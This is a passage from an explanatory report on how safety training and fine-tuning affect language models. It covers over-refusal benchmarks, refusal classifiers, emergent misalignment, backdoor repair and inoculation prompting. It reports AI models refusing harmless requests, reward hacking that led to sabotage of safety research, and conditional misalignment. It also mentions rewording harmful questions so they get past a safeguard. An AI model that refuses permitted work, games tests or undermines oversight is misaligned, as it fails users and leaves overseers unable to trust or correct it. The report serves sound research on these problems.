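Their models became much safer, and average reasoning scores rose slightly at two of the three smaller sizes they tested. These results count against the view in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) that safety training inevitably reduces general performance. But their training also included reasoning problems, which could have raised the scores and hidden some of the damage from the safety training. A better comparison would be with a model trained on the same reasoning problems but no safety data.

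The evidence for the gradient correction itself is modest. Without it, the 7-billion-weight model scored 90.6% instead of 93.1% on a mathematics test and solved two fewer programming problems. The model trained with the correction still solved ten fewer programming problems than before safety training. The method guarantees only that, to a first approximation, each step does no harm. Small errors remain, as in the toy model's table, and can add up over many steps.

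Another remedy is to average the weights from before and after training. According to the survey, Lin and colleagues found that this *model merging* worked best of the several methods they compared, though some loss remained.

Mixing and correction protect only the abilities that developers include in the data. When Sun and colleagues protected only reasoning, their model began refusing many more harmless requests. Adding examples of such requests to the training only partly reversed this increase.

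## Refusal training and the refusal of harmless requests

*Over-refusal* occurs when a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. It is a common side effect of training models to refuse harmful requests. In the simplest form of this training, developers collect harmful requests, write a refusal for each and fine-tune the model on the pairs. They may also use reinforcement learning that rewards such refusals. Both methods make openings such as "I'm sorry" more likely after requests that resemble the training examples.

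The examples don't specify which resemblances matter. Take a training set of three requests:

- "How do I kill my neighbour?" (refuse)
- "How do I kill my rival?" (refuse)
- "How do I bake bread?" (answer)

The rule "refuse if someone wants to kill a person" fits all three examples, but so does "refuse if the request contains the word *kill*". A model that learned the second rule would refuse "How do I kill a Python process?", which asks how to stop a program. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses nearly the same example and warns that stronger training against harmful requests can make a model refuse a disproportionate number of harmless ones that look similar. Real models respond to much more than single words, but the same weights handle both kinds of request, so training on one affects the other.

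Models may come close to answering some of the harmless requests they refuse. A model writes one token at a time, choosing each from a list of likely candidates. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) found that when models wrongly refuse, the list still includes tokens that would begin a normal answer.

### Measuring over-refusal

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Federico Bianchi and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA on 20,000 ordinary instructions and varied the number of added safety examples from 100 to 2,000. A few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the data, made the model much safer without significantly harming its general abilities. With too many, the model began to refuse safe prompts that resembled unsafe ones.

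XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues published the same year, was the first test suite for this problem. It has 250 hand-written safe prompts of ten types and 200 unsafe prompts that differ from them as little as possible. The unsafe prompts are necessary because a model that answered everything would get a perfect score on the safe ones. One version of Llama 2, with its original system prompt, refused 38% of the safe prompts outright.

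OR-Bench (2024) automated the process. A language model wrote harmful prompts, then rewrote them as harmless prompts that still sounded harmful, and other models filtered the results. This produced 80,000 prompts, including a hard set of about 1,000 that several strong models had refused. Across 25 models from eight families, the safer models also tended to refuse more harmless prompts. The rank correlation was about 0.9, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

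Part of that correlation may come from errors in the benchmark. For *DDOR*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three experts label 300 OR-Bench prompts, half from the hard set and half from a set of openly harmful ones. The experts judged 198 harmful, but 56 of those (28%) were labelled safe in OR-Bench. These 56 made up 37% of the 150 prompts from the hard set. A perfect model would therefore have an over-refusal rate of 37% on that sample, and a model that wrongly answered harmful prompts would have a lower rate.

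GPT-5 refused 66% of the hard set in Zhou and colleagues' tests. If 37% of the set is harmful and GPT-5 refused all of those prompts, it also refused about 46% of the safe ones. That rate is still high, but the set consists of prompts that earlier models had refused, so the rate in ordinary use would be far lower.

### Google's images of people

When Google added image generation to its Gemini app in February 2024, its tuning of the feature had two side effects. Image generators had tended to depict people too narrowly, for instance by giving everyone in a picture the same ethnicity, so Google tuned Gemini to show a range of people when a user asked for, say, football players. It also tuned the feature to avoid violent or sexually explicit images and depictions of real people.

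Three weeks after the launch, Google suspended the generation of all images of people. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) attributed the errors to tuning for variety that "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", and to the model becoming much more cautious over time than Google intended and refusing some harmless prompts entirely. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) mentions pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and an apparent refusal to depict white people.

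In both cases, a correction that suited some prompts also affected prompts it did not suit. Testing with football players would have shown the first correction working. To find the failure, Google also needed to test prompts where variety was wrong, such as historical scenes or Raghavan's example of "a white veterinarian with a dog". Google turned the feature off quickly but did not begin to restore images of people until late August, with a newer image model.

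### Moving the threshold or improving the classifier

A developer can reduce over-refusal by making the model more permissive, which lets more harmful requests through, or by making it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. A hypothetical classifier gives each request a danger score and refuses any request above a threshold. The scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around an average of 0 for harmless requests and 2 for harmful ones. A better classifier gives harmful requests an average score of 3.

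| Version | Threshold | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Original, stricter threshold | 0.5 | 30.9% | 6.7% |
| Better classifier | 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% |

The stricter threshold lowers one error rate but raises the other, while the better classifier lowers both because the two groups' scores overlap less. For any one classifier, the possible pairs of error rates form a fixed curve, called the *frontier*. Better training can move the whole curve toward lower error rates.

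Recent Claude models show both kinds of change. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results for clearly harmful and clearly benign requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Anthropic tested each model alone and with the claude.ai system prompt, which contains safety instructions.

| Model | Harmful answers, alone | Benign requests refused, alone | Harmful answers, claude.ai | Benign requests refused, claude.ai |
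|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0% | 0.47% | 0.34% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.01% | 0.46% | 0.59% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 0.09% | 1.46% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.59% | 0.80% | 1.54% |

(Harmful answers are a share of harmful requests. The tests leave out the separate classifiers that Anthropic also uses.)

For every model, the system prompt reduces harmful answers but increases needless refusals, as a stricter threshold would. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many requests are harmful. If 1% of a million requests on these sensitive subjects were harmful, the prompt would prevent 486 harmful answers from Fable 5.1 and add about 3,370 needless refusals. It would be worthwhile if an average harmful answer did more than seven times as much damage as a needless refusal. If only one request in 1,000 were harmful, a harmful answer would have to do about 70 times as much damage.

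A newer model can refuse fewer harmless requests without giving more harmful answers. On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 refused roughly 40% fewer benign requests than Fable 5 and gave about as many harmful answers. It also did better than Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 on both measures. Without the system prompt, Fable 5.1 still refused fewer benign requests than Fable 5, but it gave more harmful answers.

Over-refusal does not fall with every new model. According to *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of benign requests, compared with 0.05% for the earlier Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic also found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 on cybersecurity tasks in its coding tool, but also refused more legitimate ones.

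OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an improvement over GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 on both measures. OpenAI also checks for excessive or judgemental caveats, which a count of refusals would miss.

### Changing what the training rewards

The most direct remedy is to train on contrasting pairs of harmful and harmless requests, like those in XSTest. If the training set above also included the Python question with a normal answer, the rule about the word *kill* would no longer fit the data. However, someone has to think of the harmless requests, and the model may still refuse kinds that are missing from the training set.

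Developers can also reward answers to harmless prompts. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026), the reward on such prompts is the average of two scores, one for helpfulness and one from a language model that judges refusals. The judge's scale runs from 1, for a direct answer, to 5, for a response that scolds the user or refuses even safe related requests. If harmful prompts were mislabeled as harmless, as some are in OR-Bench, this method would reward the model for answering them.

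OpenAI introduced a training method called *safe completions* with GPT-5 in August 2025. Earlier training had taught models to judge whether a request was harmful and then either comply fully or refuse. Safe-completion training instead scores the answer, with a reward that multiplies its helpfulness by its safety. For example, a student or someone planning a murder might ask how a poison works. A recipe might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a general explanation 0.6 and 1, and a bare refusal 0.1 and 1. The rewards would then be 0, 0.6 and 0.1, so training would favour the explanation. OpenAI reported that this method made models more helpful and safer on such ambiguous requests.

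A partial answer can still contain too much. Fable 5.1 had this problem on questions about illegal drugs. In one test it declined to give an injection dose but described in detail how to make an injection safer. Anthropic's graders counted many such answers as harmful, although the answers often discouraged drug use. A bare refusal would have passed, but it might have been worse for someone who was going to inject anyway.

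For reasoning models, the timing of the safety decision also seems to matter. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) compared two existing methods, SafeChain and R2D, with one that has the model decide whether a request is safe before it starts reasoning. SafeChain, which did less damage to reasoning in Huang and colleagues' tests, reduced refusals of benign requests but gave limited protection against harmful ones. R2D gave stronger protection but refused more benign requests. Deciding first gave a better balance on every model tested, though some models still refused a noticeable share of benign requests.

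*Please refuse to answer me!* presents a method that requires no training and instead adjusts the probabilities of refusal tokens up or down as the model writes. On average, it cut refusals of harmless requests that resemble malicious ones by 10.35% and increased refusals of malicious requests by 0.13%. Both gains are small, and most of the over-refusal probably remains.

### Finding the words that trigger a refusal

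Zhou and colleagues' tool, DDOR, looks for the smallest part of a prompt that still causes a refusal. It uses *delta debugging*, which Andreas Zeller, one of the inventors of SZZ, introduced in 1999 to find the change responsible for a regression. If a model refuses any fragment containing the word *kill*, the search on "How do I kill a python process running in the background?" goes like this:

1. Cut the prompt in two and try each part. The model answers "python process running in the background" but refuses "How do I kill a", so keep the second fragment.
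2. Remove "How do". The model still refuses "I kill a".
3. Remove "I". It still refuses "kill a".
4. Try the last two words separately. It refuses only "kill", which is the trigger.

This takes six queries. In practice, the search averaged about 11 queries on XSTest's short prompts and 18 on OR-Bench's longer ones. DDOR then has another language model replace the trigger, here with "terminate", and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged.

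Across six models, rewording got answers to 86% of the wrongly refused XSTest prompts and 52% of those from OR-Bench. Rewriting whole OR-Bench prompts raised that to 64% but changed their meaning more. Zhou and colleagues also wrote 482 harmless programming requests containing known triggers and gave them to Aider, a coding assistant running on GPT-5-mini. Aider refused 191 of them but answered 121 of those after they were reworded.

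DDOR rewords the request and leaves the model unchanged, so the model will still refuse the next user who writes "kill". The method's safety is also uncertain. Zhou and colleagues argue that a harmful request keeps its meaning after rewording, so the model will still refuse it. But people who tried to break an early Anthropic safeguard had some of their best results by rewording harmful questions to sound innocent. If the OR-Bench prompts in the repair test included harmful ones mislabelled as harmless, some of the 52% were successful attacks.

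### The cost of separate classifiers

That safeguard was a pair of classifiers, one for users' requests and one for the model's answers as it wrote them. Anthropic trained them on examples generated from a *constitution*, a written list of permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The prototype resisted over 3,000 hours of attacks but refused about 44% of traffic on claude.ai.

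They then added many more kinds of harmless content to the constitution, varied the training examples more and reset the thresholds. This cut refusals to about 1.74%, and the new classifiers also stopped more of the earlier attacks in a sample. The changes seem to have improved the tradeoff between stopping attacks and allowing harmless requests, not just relaxed the threshold, although nobody had yet designed attacks against the new version.

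Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a version of its classifiers limited to chemical weapons cut the success rate of a set of automated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and the increase was not statistically significant.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared four later systems:

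| System | Traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier reading both together | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Cheap classifier, then a better one | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe of the model's internal activity, then a better classifier | 0.050% | 5.1 |

Reading the request and answer together reduced both kinds of error, because an innocent-looking answer may be a coded reply to a harmful question. A two-stage system mainly saves computing power. In the last version, the lightweight first stage flagged about 5.5% of traffic, but the second stage cleared more than 99% of the flagged traffic, so users hardly noticed the first stage's mistakes.

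Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Much of that drop came before the new design. In Cunningham and colleagues' comparison, the older design had a refusal rate of 0.073%, and going from that to 0.05% is a drop of about a third. The last system also refused more than the two before it, and its lower rate of weaknesses is uncertain because testers found only one weakness.

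Averages over all traffic also hide which users are affected most. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose more for questions about chemistry. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in 2026, it blocked the model from answering almost all biology questions, including many about everyday health. The system passed these questions to a less capable model instead of refusing them, which made each mistake less harmful. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early estimate that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch to the other model, but a biologist would have encountered it constantly.

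Anthropic had chosen a wide safety margin so that it could release the model while it improved the classifier. In August it rewrote the constitution with more detailed exceptions for benign uses and retrained the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), this cut biology questions passed to the weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful content, but did not publish how often it missed such content. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the reduction came from more accurate classification and how much from a narrower safety margin.

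Judging the text of a request more accurately also can't prevent every error. Making a live vaccine requires growing the same pathogen that a weapon might use, so a vaccine researcher and an attacker could send the same question. A classifier given only that question, however accurate, must either refuse the researcher or help the attacker. To tell them apart, a developer needs information about the user. Anthropic now gives verified life scientists access to models with looser safeguards, which reduces wrong refusals for them but not for researchers who can't or don't apply.

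## Narrow fine-tuning that changes behaviour broadly

Fine-tuning can change a model's answers on subjects unrelated to the training examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that had a security vulnerability the answer didn't mention. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*, and *Nature* published their work in 2026.

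Two kinds of control model did not become broadly misaligned. One was trained on secure code. The other was trained on the same insecure code, but the users in its examples asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. The effect therefore depended on whether the user had asked for insecure code, as well as on the code itself.

The size of the effect depends on the model and on how researchers ask. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues found the strongest effects in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, added results for GPT-4.1 and for questions that resemble the training data:

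| Training data | Test questions | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code only | Ordinary | 20% | – |
| Insecure code only | Worded to suggest coding | 65% | – |
| 90% insecure code, 10% good chat answers | Ordinary | Under 0.4% | Under 2.1% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% good chat answers | Answer requested as a Python string | 25.0% | 43.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat answers | Answer requested as a Python string | 22.3% | 31.2% |
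| Insecure code requested for teaching | Worded as a request for a class | 0.3% | 7.1% |

(Percentages are misaligned answers. The dashes mark combinations without a published figure here.)

The last row corrects the original finding about the teaching control. A GPT-4.1 model trained on the control's data looks safe until a question mentions preparing materials for a class.

### The persona explanation

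OpenAI researchers Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) propose a mechanism in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. A model learns to imitate many kinds of character in its first stage of training, on a huge collection of text. Fine-tuning on insecure code strengthens its tendency to imitate characters who would write such code, so it also takes on the rest of their behaviour.

A hypothetical calculation shows why the user's request matters. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of a helpful character over a malicious one. When asked for ordinary code, the helpful character hides a vulnerability in it 1% of the time and the malicious one 50% of the time. Each insecure example multiplies the odds on the malicious character by 50, so after three examples the odds are 125 to 1 in its favour. If the user asks for insecure code for a class, both characters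 would supply it, so the odds don't change. Real training moves the weights in small steps and needs far more than three examples, but it likewise strengthens whatever makes the examples more likely.

Wang and colleagues looked for such characters with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, in this case 2.1 million of them. They took the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on flawed data and tested them by *steering*, which means adding a feature to the model's activity, or subtracting it, while the model writes. Ten features had the strongest effect on misalignment. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

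They chose the ten features for their power to steer misalignment, so the steering results alone are weaker evidence than they look. Stronger evidence is that the features chosen this way represent toxic and sarcastic characters. Reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning to give bad advice also mentioned other personas in their reasoning, including a "bad boy persona", though they had received only a score for each answer and no text to copy. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four models with downloadable weights. These features could raise misalignment to as much as 62% or bring it back almost to normal. The web documents most closely associated with them told stories of villains and domination.

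A single evil character does not fully explain the misbehaviour, though. Steering with the toxic persona increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, and no one feature reproduced the full pattern of misbehaviour in any fine-tuned model.

### Whether a fix could have the same effect

The researchers in these experiments put the flaws in the data on purpose, whereas a developer who is fixing a model trains it on answers believed to be good. That is a large difference. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct code or correct advice, it did not become misaligned. Emergent misalignment is therefore not evidence that corrective training normally makes a model malicious. (There was one partial exception. After five to ten steps of training on harmless answers written by people, GPT-4o became slightly incoherent and gave some misaligned answers.)

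The training data for a fix could still include flawed examples by accident, but it would take many to cause misalignment. In Wang and colleagues' mixtures of good and bad data, misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, or when 75% of the code was insecure. The toxic persona feature became more active with only 5% bad data, when the tests still detected no misalignment, so its activity might serve as an early warning.

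A flawed reward signal is a more realistic danger. Researchers call shortcuts like those in Google's training run *reward hacking*. For instance, a model rewarded for passing tests might end the program before any test runs. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat in the company's own training environments later sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. The researchers then gave the models ordinary safety training, based on which answers people preferred in chat-like conversations. According to Dubiński and colleagues, misalignment disappeared from chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model worked as an agent. In software terms, the safety training was an incomplete fix, and a developer who tested only chat would have missed the remaining misalignment.

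Attempts to reproduce this with open models have had mixed results. A 2026 study from the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom's *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained four models with 7 billion to 120 billion weights. Most of the models learned to cheat. In the runs it lists in detail, average misalignment ranged from about 2% to 15%. Nearly all of the highest scores came from one test, in which a model can frame a colleague for misconduct, and one 7-billion-weight model did so 71% of the time. In one set-up, the largest model became less misaligned than before.

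Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a more consistent effect in Llama 3.3 70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, which a model can usually pass only by cheating, and misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat. OpenAI's result falls in between. Its reward-hacking model scored 0% on the main misalignment test but became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Reward hacking can clearly lead to other bad behaviour, but nobody can yet predict how much it will do so in a given model.

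### Correcting a single fact

Developers can try to avoid such effects by changing as little as possible. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues published ROME, a method that changes one fact by altering weights in a single layer. It could make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, for instance. But in 2023 Roi Cohen and colleagues showed that a model often failed to update other facts that followed from the edited one. In 2024 Wanli Yang and colleagues found that even a single edit with ROME could occasionally cause severe damage to a model's performance on unrelated tasks. Akshat Gupta and colleagues traced these collapses to irregularities in the method's implementation.

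*The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) tested edits under realistic conditions and found a success rate of 38.5%, compared with 96.8% in earlier tests. Current methods also failed badly after 1,000 successive edits.

Editing works even less well on a fault that is not a single fact. In *Patcher*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) tried ROME on models with a *backdoor*, a hidden phrase that makes a model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. On a news-classification task with one type of backdoor, the edit was an incomplete fix, because the backdoor still worked 95% of the time, and it also caused a regression, with accuracy falling from 90% to 83%.

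### Damage close to the repair

A general test can miss the damage if it is concentrated near the behaviour that the developer fixed. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, measured this for patches against jailbreaks. They collected 400 cases in which one of eight open models had given usable help with a harmful request. For each case they tested, they generated 29 similar prompts:

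- 19 harmful variants, such as paraphrases, translations and misspellings, which the patched model should refuse.
- Five harmless prompts with the same structure as the original.
- Five harmless prompts that reuse its most alarming words.

In Gu and colleagues' terms, the harmful variants measure the patch's coverage and the harmless ones measure its disruption. The patches in this study do not retrain the model. They steer its internal activity towards refusal while it runs. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge:

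| Patch | Harmful prompts refused | Similar harmless prompts answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 97.1% | 68.3% |
| AlphaSteer | 87.7% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| AdaSteer | 88.5% | 65.3% | 62.5% |
| AST | 88.4% | 47.8% | 62.1% |
| CAST | 81.5% | 70.8% | 68.2% |

CAST lowered the model's MMLU score by less than 0.1 points, but the model stopped answering about a quarter of the harmless prompts. A developer who tested only general knowledge would have missed this problem.

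The damage is avoidable. On Qwen2.5 3B, AlphaSteer raised refusals of harmful prompts from 40.1% to 92.5%, while answers to harmless ones fell only from 98.6% to 94.2%. AST, which applies its correction to every prompt, left the smallest Gemma model answering only 28.4% of the harmless prompts. The other methods adjust the correction to the prompt or limit its effect on harmless ones, which probably explains why they did less damage. As with OR-Bench's hard set, over-refusal would be far less common in ordinary use than in these tests.

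### Reversing the shift with good data

A small amount of further training can reduce emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%. The same amount of correct but unrelated health advice reduced them to 0.5%. Training on secure code also repaired the original behaviour, whereas the model trained on health advice was more likely to go on writing insecure code.

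The order of training seems to matter a lot. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 good chat answers, so good data made up about 63% of the total. When they asked for answers in the form of a Python string, only 0.41% were misaligned. When they mixed the two kinds of data from the start, 22.3% of answers on the same test were misaligned, even with 80% good data. These results support Wang and colleagues' advice to check data near the end of training most carefully.

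Even 0.41% was about ten times the rate on ordinary questions. Dubiński and colleagues call this *conditional misalignment*, because it appears only when a prompt resembles the bad training data. In their simplest demonstration, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison, while the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers about being bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. A tester who didn't know about the poisoned fish recipes would have little reason to ask about fishing.

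### Penalising changes elsewhere

A developer can also add a penalty to the training loss for departing from the old model's behaviour:

L(θ) = L_fix(θ) + λ · D(P₀ ‖ P_θ).

L_fix measures how far the model is from the corrected answers, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. P₀ and P_θ are the probabilities that the old and new models give to each possible next token. D is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between them:

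D(P₀ ‖ P_θ) = Σ P₀(t) · log(P₀(t) / P_θ(t)),

summed over all possible tokens t. It is zero if the two models agree exactly. Suppose the old model begins a reply with "Sure" 90% of the time and "Sorry" 10% of the time. If the new model changes this to 80% and 20%, the divergence is 0.04. If it reverses the two figures, the divergence is 1.76. The penalty therefore tolerates small shifts and strongly resists large ones.

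*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) describes a version of the penalty that is calculated on the fine-tuning examples, but this version also resists the change that the developer wants. The developer can instead calculate the penalty on other prompts, where behaviour should stay the same.

Gao and colleagues' method, Patcher, takes the second approach to repair a backdoor after a user has reported one bad answer. It first finds the words in the prompt that most affected the probability of that answer, which are probably the trigger. It then trains the model on 150 harmful prompts, with and without the trigger, and 150 harmless ones. The loss is

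L = L_refuse + L_KL-harm + L_KL-safe.

The first term rewards refusals of harmful prompts. The other two keep the model close to its old behaviour on harmful prompts without the trigger, which it already refused, and on harmless prompts. Gao and colleagues removed parts of the loss to see what each did. On a task that involves judging whether film reviews are positive or negative, the results across five types of backdoor were:

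| Training loss | Backdoor attacks that worked | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 95–99% | 94–95% |
| Refusal term only | 1–5% | 49% |
| KL terms only | 92–98% | 92–93% |
| All three terms | 0–1% | 92–94% |

Without the KL terms, the repair removed the backdoor but left the model no better than chance at judging reviews. Adding these terms limited the loss to one to three percentage points of accuracy. Losses on other tasks were sometimes larger, up to about five points on news classification. The accuracy tests would not reveal the kind of over-refusal that PatchBench measures, so a test that covers both would be useful.

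A KL penalty can also hide a problem. When Golechha and colleagues used one during reinforcement learning, their models still learned to cheat, but more often wrote reasoning that looked like an honest attempt at the problem. The penalty may have kept the reasoning close to its old form while the reward changed the final answer. This explanation is tentative because they compared only a few runs. The outcome resembles that of Google's accidental penalty on reasoning.

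### Changing what the bad behaviour implies

*Inoculation prompting* changes the training prompt instead. If the data contain an unwanted behaviour, the developer adds an instruction that asks for it during training, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, give the example of telling a model to write code that works only on the supplied test case. They recommend choosing the instruction that most strongly brings out the behaviour in the model before it is trained. In the calculation with two characters, such an instruction makes the helpful character about as likely as the malicious one to produce the bad code, so the example is no longer evidence for the malicious character.

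According to Dubiński and colleagues, this cut emergent misalignment by 75 to 90% in Anthropic's reward-hacking study, and the company has started using it to train Claude. Jose and Stastny also found it effective. Their models still cheated, but otherwise behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues found no clear benefit.

The suppressed behaviour can return, however. In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained models on insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The models behaved well by default, but telling them that they wrote insecure code brought back some of the misalignment, and telling them that they wrote secure code also did so to a degree.

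Dubiński and colleagues found an extreme case in which fine-tuning data led GPT-4.1 to claim to be Hitler in 31% of answers when asked its name in a particular format. They inoculated ten models with a training instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Seven then made the claim in at most 1% of answers. When the test prompt included the same instruction, the rate was close to 100%, and an instruction *never* to adopt unexpected characters could also trigger the claim.

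Training on a model's own answers weakens this effect. When GPT-4.1 was trained on deliberately false trivia answers, the original instruction brought out misalignment in 21.6% of its answers if another model had written the training data, but 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written it. Including written reasoning in the data also weakened the effect in a different model. Anthropic's reinforcement learning uses both the model's own answers and written reasoning, which may be why inoculation worked better there. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes adding the instruction only to examples that contain the unwanted behaviour, and pairing clean examples with neutral or opposite instructions, so that fewer prompts act as triggers.

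Before teaching a model to cheat, Jose and Stastny tried to inoculate it by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even under hostile questioning, and rated its own cheating more favourably. These answers suggested that the fix had worked, but when the model learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. On a combined scale, four runs with the documents scored 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for five runs without them.
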